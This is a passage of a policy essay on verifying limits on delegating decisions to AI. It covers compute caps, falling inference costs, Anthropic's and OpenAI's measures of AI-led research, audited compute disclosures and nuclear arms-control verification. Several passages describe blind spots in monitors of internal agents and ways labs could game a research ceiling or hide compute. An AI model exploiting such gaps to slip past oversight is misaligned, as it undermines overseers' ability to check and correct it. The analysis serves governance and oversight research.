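Now suppose the insurer gives each file to an AI agent. The agent looks up weather records, compares the repair estimate with local prices, and checks its own draft several times before it refuses or pays. It uses 5 million tokens per file on a model ten times larger than Maverick:

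5 million × 3.4 × 10¹¹ = 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per file

One file takes more compute than the first office uses in a day. The insurer would need about 1,000 chips for 10,000 files. Agents often reread the same text at each step, and providers can store intermediate results to avoid repeating the work, so the true figure might be several times lower.

The agent uses about 17,000 times as much compute as the small model to make the same 10,000 decisions. The insurer delegates the same amount in both cases, because no person looks at a claim unless the customer appeals. A compute cap low enough to stop the agent would still let the small model decide about 170 million claims a day. It would also stop an insurer whose agents write equally long investigations for staff who read them and decide the claims themselves.

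### How fast the price is falling

Companies rarely publish how much computation their models use, so most evidence on how the cost of a decision changes comes from prices. The estimates vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things.

In an early analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the price per token for models that matched earlier milestones on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. But newer models often generate many more tokens before they answer, so the price per answer doesn't necessarily fall with the price per token.

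*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by its price at the time, taken from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. It estimates that, among models offering the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate varied with difficulty. On the science benchmark, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

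The newest estimate is also fairly high, at a 13-fold fall in cost per year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks over time. In their example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on the science questions in early 2025 for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

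*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. It estimates how list prices across the market changed for a given level of capability, rather than following the cheapest model. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (interval 10% to 59%), though it didn't fall in the last six months of that period. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gets similar results, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

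For delegation, the price of completing a task matters more than the price of a token. Zhu could not establish that the price per task fell after adjusting for quality, but this isn't evidence that it stayed flat. Zhu applied token counts that the testing company Artificial Analysis made once, in the summer of 2026, to all the earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch's data, so Zhu concedes that the 13-fold figure can't be tested with them.

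An insurer can save money on claims by switching to the cheapest adequate model, so Epoch's measure seems closer to what a regulator should worry about. An insurer that stays with one supplier would see results more like Zhu's. These estimates all rest on benchmarks or list prices, though, and real work includes more than answering test questions. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post pointed out that a company also pays for retries, checks and the person who signs off, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. If so, human sign-off would make up a growing share of the bill, and the insurer would have more reason to remove it.

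### How a fixed threshold decays

Only part of the decline in inference prices weakens a cap measured in FLOP. Algorithmic progress weakens it by reducing the number of FLOP behind a decision. For example, developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or train a model to reason in fewer words. Competition can cut a provider's profit margin, and better chips can make each FLOP cheaper, but neither reduces the number of FLOP used.

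To isolate this part, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which probably have thin profit margins because any company can serve them. After dividing out hardware improvements, they found a roughly threefold gain each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure for the science questions, 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

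*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the threefold gain with Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, and with Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. All three amount to a halving every six to eight months. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher rate, about 60-fold a year, although its author concedes that the data leave out proprietary models. The trend is older than language models. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the compute needed to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years.

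Suppose a regulator set a threshold of 1,000 chips today because the agent needs that many for 10,000 claims. The table shows how many of the same chips the agent would need for the same work in later years.

| Time | Slow progress (1.54-fold a year) | Central estimate (3.22-fold) | Fast progress (6.75-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one year | 650 | 310 | 150 |
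| After two years | 420 | 100 | 22 |
| After three years | 270 | 30 | 3 |

On the central estimate, after three years an insurer with 1,000 chips could let the agent decide about 330,000 claims a day without crossing the threshold. If the regulator counted chips instead of FLOP, the threshold would weaken even faster, because new chips do more computation than old ones.

A limit on FLOP per second could also miss some of the growth in what chips can do. According to Epoch AI's November listing, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

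The regulator could lower the threshold every year, but she would have to guess the rate. If she cut it 3.22-fold a year, after three years it would be nine times too tight if progress had been slow, or nine times too loose if progress had been fast. A threshold of 30 chips would also cover many more ordinary businesses, while the office that uses Maverick would still be far below it.

Training thresholds differ from delegation thresholds because developers keep using more compute to train each new model. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed one fixed training threshold by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. An insurer has no comparable reason to use more compute each year to decide a claim for a flooded kitchen.

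Open-weight models add to the problem, since anyone can run them outside monitored sites. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber skills of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues cite a general lag of a few months to a year. Cyber skills may be a poor guide to claims handling, but if the lag is similar there, a task that only a leading provider's model can do today could move to an insurer's own servers within about a year, and it would take less compute by then.

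### The hardest decisions

The case for a cap is much stronger when only the most capable agents can make the decision. Any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models were bigger and generated more reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on one widely used set of tests. If a government capped the insurer at 100 chips, the agent could decide only 1,000 of the 10,000 files, and the insurer would have to handle the other 9,000 another way. If the cap also applied to its competitors, complying wouldn't put the insurer at a disadvantage.

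Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has given a reason to expect high inference costs to last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and replies to it. Developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards success. Ord thinks this mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so customers must pay for them to get the benefit. He estimates from OpenAI's published charts that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time somebody uses the model.

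Epoch AI agrees that the newest abilities are expensive to use but doubts that they will stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI also thinks the evidence for Ord's 10,000 figure is thin, because the figure comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis.

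Epoch AI's reply seems right about most delegated work, which doesn't need the newest model for long. If efficiency improves at the central rate in the table, the insurer's 100 chips would be enough for the agent to decide all 10,000 files in about two years. With fast progress, it would take little more than one year, and with slow progress, more than five. The cap would delay full delegation, which might be worthwhile if a government used the time to write better rules.

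The decline could also slow. Epoch AI expects that models below some number of parameters will be too small to be good general agents, and notes that small models trained to imitate large ones score better on benchmarks than their real abilities justify. A small model might therefore handle windscreen claims well but fail on a claim nobody anticipated. For decisions like that, a cap could work for longer than the table suggests.

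People also disagree about what the rising token counts mean. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more compute on the same task from taking on larger tasks. If an agent uses 5 million tokens because it is doing a loss adjuster's whole investigation, it makes sense to compare its cost with the loss adjuster's pay. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the agent's 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would cost about $7. A claims handler who earned $30 an hour and spent fifteen minutes on the file would cost $7.50. If the rent stayed the same, one year of progress at the central rate would cut the agent's cost to about $2.20. The insurer would soon have a strong reason to switch to the agent, and only the cap would prevent it from doing so.

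A chip shortage might limit delegation even without a cap. Epoch AI estimates, in a summary listed in *The finances of AI*, that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, it expects that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable systems while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper models.

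An insurer under a cap would probably do the same. It could keep the agent for its 1,000 most difficult files and give the other 9,000 to a model like Maverick, which would need about 5% of one chip. Reading each of those 9,000 files for fifteen minutes would take about 280 people. The cap would change which model refused most of the claims, and perhaps make the refusals worse, without bringing any people back.

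## Measuring how much AI research is led by AI

A compute cap limits delegation only indirectly, while the research ceiling would limit it directly by letting AI lead no more than a quarter of a developer's AI research. Someone would then have to measure how much of the research AI leads. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this from their own research departments.

Before that, outsiders had little evidence. Benchmarks show what a model can do in a test, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that they can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

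### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's measure, the R&D (research and development) Automation Index, divides work into tasks, such as designing an experiment or monitoring a training run. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which published what it calls a first attempt at a full list of the tasks in AI research. Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far it thought current AI systems automated it. Anthropic applied the scale to its own work, using Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

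The table sets the most important levels beside the claims office. The comparison with the claims office is only an illustration.

| Level | What it means in research | A similar arrangement in the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | No AI takes part | Staff read and decide every file themselves |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | A staff member tells the AI which clauses to check and what to draft |
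| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | The AI proposes an outcome and a staff member signs (arrangement B) |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, works out a solution, tests it and puts it into use with nobody involved | The AI decides (arrangement C) |

In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development. By August it led 26%, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic rated none of the work it measured as AL5.

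If the figure is right, Anthropic was just over the sample research ceiling in August. But at least 64% of its work was at AL3, so a small disagreement about where AL3 ends would change the result a lot. If the raters had put a tenth of the AL3 work one level too low, the true share would be about 32%. If they had put a tenth of the AL4 work one level too high, it would be about 23%, and Anthropic would be under the ceiling.

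The raters were Anthropic's own models, so Claude helped to judge how much of the company's work Claude had led. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. A model might give too much credit to an agent that writes long, confident reports of its work. It might also miss a researcher who chose the problem in an unrecorded conversation. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, and small rating errors can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. But agents probably left more written records in August than in February, which could have increased the bias.

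The share of research tasks that AI leads can also rise without anyone giving up a decision. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work that AI does a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a laboratory's researchers lead 100 tasks. They keep leading all of them and also have AI lead 35 small experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. AI now leads 35 of the 135 tasks, or 26%.

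### What "supervises" could mean

At AL4 a person supervises, which could mean paying close attention or almost none. The office that reads before signing and the office that signs without reading have logs that look the same, so a rater working from those logs would put both at AL4.

Anthropic's researchers can't be supervising its agents by approving each step. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any time in August, and that Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month, or more than 370 a second. The researchers must be supervising whole tasks, perhaps by setting the goal, looking in occasionally and judging the result.

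An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, though, so neither would flag an agent for quietly choosing the wrong research question.

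### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI set a target in autumn 2025 of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the target. It defines an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days.

This is a claim about ability, while Anthropic's 26% describes how the company divides its work. A laboratory could have a capable intern and give it little to do, so OpenAI added several measures of use. Before June, its agents worked less than the people in its research organisation, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more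 than $7,000.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens into Epoch AI's six categories of research work: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

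That may well be true, but the token shares are weak evidence for it. Suppose a researcher asks an agent which of five experiments to continue. The agent names one in a few tokens, then writes 50,000 tokens of code for it, so nearly all the tokens count as building. If the researcher always follows the agent's choice, the agent is deciding what the team works on, just as a one-word "deny" can settle a claim.

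The more useful figure is how often people intervened. OpenAI used a classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and the agents finished the rest without any intervention. So researchers were at least watching, but an intervention might be a correction to the whole approach or just a reminder of where a file is. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those probably include much of the research in which judgement matters most, since it can take months to learn whether an idea was any good.

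Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a measure of dependence, meaning how much the choice of research would change if the AI's advice changed. Their figures also can't be compared with each other. OpenAI measured tokens and running time, while Anthropic rated tasks, and OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

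### An outside check on Anthropic

Before Anthropic built the index, it surveyed its staff about using its models. The research section of its February risk report relied partly on that survey. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section and concluded in May that the survey results were little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In October, employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence too, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person working faster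 doesn't mean the company speeds up by the same amount.

METR's researchers then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Staff told them that AI mostly assisted researchers and that fully autonomous contributions played a small part.

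METR's study measures speed, which doesn't show whether people or AI lead the research. A laboratory could double its pace while people directed every experiment, if the AI wrote the code quickly enough. It could also hand whole projects to AI and gain nothing because the projects were dull. So METR's result is compatible with Anthropic's 26% but doesn't confirm it.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as calling its access to Anthropic's internal data "unprecedented", but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's published report. METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder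 for others to check. He defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. The public therefore has to trust METR, which needed Anthropic's invitation to investigate.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could check the index by drawing tasks at random, reading the records and asking the people involved. If the true share were 26%, a sample of 400 tasks would usually give an answer within about four percentage points. To show that a laboratory at 26% was over a 25% ceiling, the evaluators would need to sample about 7,400 tasks and rate every one correctly.

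### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, would start with how developers use their compute instead. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that developers regularly report this and that outside auditors check the reports. He wants this system in place so that governments or companies can slow down AI development and prove that they have done so. He argues that even a rule that doesn't mention compute needs audited reports, because a company could break the rule on unmonitored chips.

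Dean and Larsen, whose compute log would also help to enforce a pause, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job. For research jobs, the entry includes the owner, the code and the datasets. For inference, it includes the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and a transcript unless the contract forbids keeping one.
2. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into "capabilities" work, which makes AI more able, and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its hardware is idle.
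3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and likely errors.
4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example, capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training. Safeguards, other research and idle chips account for the rest.

The sorting depends on what counts as capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen admit is "hard to give a crisp definition". They would include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. For example, an experiment that makes a model explain its reasoning more clearly might help safety researchers, but it would count if it also produced a better model. They don't think the exact line matters much, as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has labeled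 as something else.

To catch capabilities projects filed under other categories, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from those categories, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in those categories went to capabilities work, the chance of drawing at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45%. A reader would also have to recognise the project as capabilities work from the company's own description.

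Dean and Larsen expect an error of up to about 6% even with the extra auditing they recommend. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer with 200,000 chips could hide the use of 12,000 of them. At the speed assumed in the chip-accounting example, those chips could do about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so the error matters for a cap on training. Dean and Larsen also list dangers that better accounting wouldn't remove, including lying by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. They therefore want false reports to carry legal consequences, first under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and later through financial filings or direct regulation.

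A company's internal compute records can show the effects of a rule. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because it might have dangerous hacking skills. The following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but the chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's researchers had moved their experiments to other models. A government that saw only the Astra figure would have greatly overestimated how much research had slowed.

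### The purpose of a job and the person behind it

An audited disclosure could show that 64% of a laboratory's compute went into making AI more capable, but the research ceiling concerns who led that work. Suppose a team of scientists chooses each experiment at one laboratory, while at another an AI agent chooses the same experiments, using an account that a scientist lent it. The same jobs run on the same chips for the same purpose. Both laboratories would report 64%, and the auditor would be right to approve both reports.

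The log that Dean and Larsen propose would give some evidence of how much research AI leads. Each research job would point to the agent that started it, if an agent did, and each entry for internal inference would point to any research jobs it had launched. An auditor could add up the compute used by jobs that agents launched and ask about any steep rise. This would be firmer evidence than a rating Claude made from Slack messages, because the log would record each launch as it happened.

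The person or agent that launches a job may not be the one that chose it. If a scientist planned forty experiments in detail and told an agent to run them all, the log would attribute all forty to the agent. If she pasted an agent's plan into a terminal and started the job herself, the log would show a human launch. Laboratories could therefore comply with a ceiling on AI launches by hiring someone to start the jobs, much as the insurer could move from arrangement C to B with four people.

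These records would be more useful for checking a rule that Lifland mentions, an "internal deployment lag", which would make a company wait before using a new model in its own research. Researchers can't hand decisions to a model they aren't allowed to run, so the lag would limit delegation for a while without anyone having to measure delegation. An auditor would check that no internal job used the restricted model. She would also have to rule out that the company got around the rule by using the model through its public service, or by using a competitor's model, and bringing the results into its research.

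### Thresholds for slowing research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for "pacing" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the case for this, called "pacing" a vague term and proposed a conditional version. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and talent into serving customers, new applications, or research on safety and on society's defences. Under this proposal, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

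IFP hasn't set the thresholds and asks for "rigorous analysis" first. Its account of the evidence shows why setting them would be difficult. It divides AI research into software engineering and "research taste", or deciding which experiments are worth trying. AI has improved quickly and measurably at engineering, and the evidence suggests fast improvement in research taste too, though less clearly. A limit on delegation would mostly concern research taste, since a scientist who lets an AI write the code for her chosen experiment gives up much less control than one who lets it choose the experiment.

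Most of IFP's recommendations aim to find out more about automated research. It wants companies to publish information on trends in it, and Congress to protect whistleblowers and require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks. It also proposes a consortium to build verification tools, prizes for such tools, and a data centre designed to be fully verifiable. The data centre would help with the inventory of chips and the log of jobs, but whistleblowers and company records seem more likely to reveal whether people or AI chose the experiments.

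Aaron Scher of MIRI considers a similar mix of methods for a stricter policy, an international agreement that bans some AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which MIRI describes as early work, lists 28 possible ways to verify such a ban, including inference screening, whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some aren't ready to use, and Scher warns that some might prove undesirable on closer study. He leaves open which research the agreement would prohibit.

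A search warrant might turn up emails in which a research director tells her staff to follow the agents' plans without discussion, and a whistleblower might report that nobody had overruled the agents for months. Counting chips could not provide such evidence. But investigators would have a simpler task under Scher's ban, because it wouldn't matter who had led the forbidden work. They would look for experiments on a banned topic, which leave code and data behind. Under the research ceiling, they would have to judge how each of thousands of lawful experiments came about.

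### What laboratories have that insurers lack

Measurement was possible at Anthropic and OpenAI partly because there are few frontier developers, so a small organisation like METR can study one closely for eleven weeks. Nobody could do that for thousands of insurers. AI research also uses a lot of compute, so a log of jobs covers a large part of the work, and a missing job leaves some compute unaccounted for. The claims office, by contrast, uses 6% of one chip when running a model the size of Maverick.

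The developers also hold all the relevant records. Anthropic makes the model, runs it and employs the researchers who use it, so it has the computing logs, the agents' transcripts and the staff's messages. In insurance, by contrast, the provider has the computing logs and the insurer has the approval records.

An insurer could rate a random sample of 400 claims on Epoch AI's scale more easily than Anthropic can rate its research, because every claim file ends on a specific date with a payment or a refusal, whereas research tasks have vague boundaries and nobody can count them exactly. A benefits agency could also rate a sample of its claims, and a legislature could order it to. A nuclear command post's records would be secret, and it would have few decisions to sample.

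The insurer would have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic and OpenAI released their figures during a public argument about slowing AI, and OpenAI says the law should require companies to track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may see a high figure as good news. An insurer that announced AI led 90% of its refusals could expect complaints and lawsuits.

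AI companies might also become less open if a ceiling came into force. Anthropic faced no penalty when it reported 26%. If figures above 25% were penalized, it could lower its own by giving agents more detailed instructions, since the scale separates AL3 from AL4 partly by how closely a person directs the work. Researchers could ask another agent to write those instructions.

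## Arms control: counted weapons and operational posture

Nuclear arms control has much the same difficulty as the research ceiling. Governments can count missiles fairly well, but they struggle to check operational posture. Posture is how a military holds and commands its weapons, including where the missiles point, how soon crews could fire them and who may give the order. The launch rule concerns posture because it reserves that order for a human.

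### How New START counted warheads

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia from 2011 to February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each side could also have no more than 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in service.

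The two governments began by exchanging lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, with the location of each and the number of warheads on each deployed missile. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* describes how they repeated the exchange twice a year. They also sent notices between exchanges. For example, Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and again when it arrived, so that American satellites could follow it.

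Every missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner applied the identifier using its own technology, could never change it, and had to repeat it on a missile's canister and on or near its launcher. Inspectors could read it from a spot that their escort chose. A missile whose identifier was not on the list was evidence of a violation, even if inspectors knew nothing about the owner's plans.

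Inspectors then checked a sample. Each side could make 18 short-notice visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. On a visit to a missile or submarine base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the casings that each protect a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The hosts could cover the casings, so the inspectors learned how many there were without seeing their design.

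If a state had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one. Fifty checks over five years would raise that to 99.5%. These figures assume the state had no time to swap missiles before the inspectors arrived, which the short notice and the identifiers made difficult.

The negotiators changed the counting rule for weapons that inspectors could not count. A heavy bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, but both sides normally kept those weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found empty aircraft. The treaty therefore counted each bomber as one warhead. It set no limit on warheads that had been taken off their launchers.

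According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), the pandemic halted New START inspections in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it ended, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia says it will respect the limits for as long as the United States does, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Donald Trump wants a new treaty, and China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage.

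Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable and made no arms-control commitments. Warheads are as easy to count as they were in 2019, but neither the United States nor Russia can send inspectors to count the other's.

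### Neutron readings at Soviet missile bases

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspectors had to determine whether a closed container held a banned missile or a permitted one, which is closer to the problem of telling arrangement B from arrangement C in the claims office.

The Soviet Union planned to convert some bases for the banned SS-20 missile into bases for the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres and was therefore outside the treaty. Both travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, so the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, and nuclear warheads give off neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes what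 the two sides agreed:

1. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured the neutrons coming from both kinds of missile at two Soviet bases. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
2. On later visits, inspectors measured only the outside of each canister, while their hosts watched and kept the same data.
3. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile counted as permitted. If not, the hosts had to open the canister.
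4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

Three similar warheads would emit about 200% more neutrons than one, so a 50% limit left plenty of room for measurement error. The Americans learned very little else from the readings. According to another Federation of American Scientists account, the Soviet side proposed letting American inspectors at the Votkinsk factory weigh, measure and scan any rail car large and heavy enough to hold an INF missile.

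Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with AI, where a model's parameters and code give no outward sign of whether it would start a war or obey an order to hold fire. A limit on delegation is even harder to verify, because researchers who could predict everything a model would write still would not know whether an officer read it before acting.

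Inspections also had trouble under the INF Treaty when a dispute depended on how far a missile could fly. American officials accused Russia of deploying a missile, the 9M729, with a range of more than 500 kilometres, which Russia denied. An inspector can't see how far a parked missile would fly, and it may be capable of a range that its owner has never tested. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

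### Promises about posture

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by the end of May their countries would no longer aim strategic missiles at each other. The United States gave some of its missiles targets in the open ocean. This may have made an accidental launch less dangerous, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes without visibly changing the missiles. To check the pledge, an inspector would have to read the target data in the launch computers. Governments would be unlikely to permit that, because the data would show what they planned to destroy. Even if they did, crews could change the targets back soon after the inspection.

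Detargeting is probably the arms-control promise most like a limit on delegation, since both detargeting and the insurer's switch from arrangement B to arrangement C are changes of settings.

A no-first-use pledge is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy has used them already. China has had one since its first nuclear test in 1964. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, which Russia dropped in 1993. After German reunification, researchers found East German records of Warsaw Pact exercises that included early nuclear strikes, and many Western analysts concluded that Soviet planners had not taken the pledge seriously. An inspector could look for that kind of evidence, such as training for a first strike, short-range weapons close to a border, or warheads already mounted on missiles. But a state whose forces are suited to retaliation could still decide to fire first, and an inspector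 can't observe a decision that nobody has made yet.

Alert levels are easier to see. In 1991 George H. W. Bush ordered American strategic bombers off alert and stood down an older type of land-based missile, and Mikhail Gorbachev soon announced similar steps. Satellites can show whether armed bombers are waiting beside a runway. Later proposals to take missiles off alert range from opening a safety switch inside each silo to moving the warheads elsewhere. An inspector could confirm either step, but technicians could close a switch soon after she left, while putting a warhead back would take much longer. Submarines are harder to inspect because letting inspectors aboard at sea would reveal the submarines' locations. Critics fear that in a crisis both sides would rush to put their missiles back on alert, and that each would take the other's rush as preparation for an attack.

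The closest commitment to the launch rule came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree on a way to verify it. An inspector could ask to see the consoles from which officers send launch orders, the codes that authenticate those orders, and any connections between the consoles and software, but these are part of one of the most secret systems either state has. Finding a human at every console would establish only that humans hold formal authority, because a commander who always followed a warning system's advice would also pass the inspection.

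The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, known in the West as the "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. As former Soviet officers described it, sensors monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and the system checked whether the military command was still communicating. A small crew in a bunker could then launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire. Western analysts argued for years about how much the crew decided and how much was automated. They had satellites that could photograph Soviet silos, but they learned about the crew only when people who had worked on the system talked about it after the Cold War.

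### The price of being inspected

Inspectors could have answered some of these questions if governments had let them in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why governments usually refuse. A deal has to be transparent enough for each side to notice cheating, but also secure, meaning that inspections don't reveal so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. Often no level of access satisfies both conditions.

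In their model, state A monitors and state B might secretly arm. Arming costs B an amount k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, B gains G. If it fails, A still notices the attempt with probability τ. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and A can offer B those savings, S, as a reward that it withdraws if it catches B cheating. Leaving aside the lower value of later gains, a deal without inspectors can hold only if:

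(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

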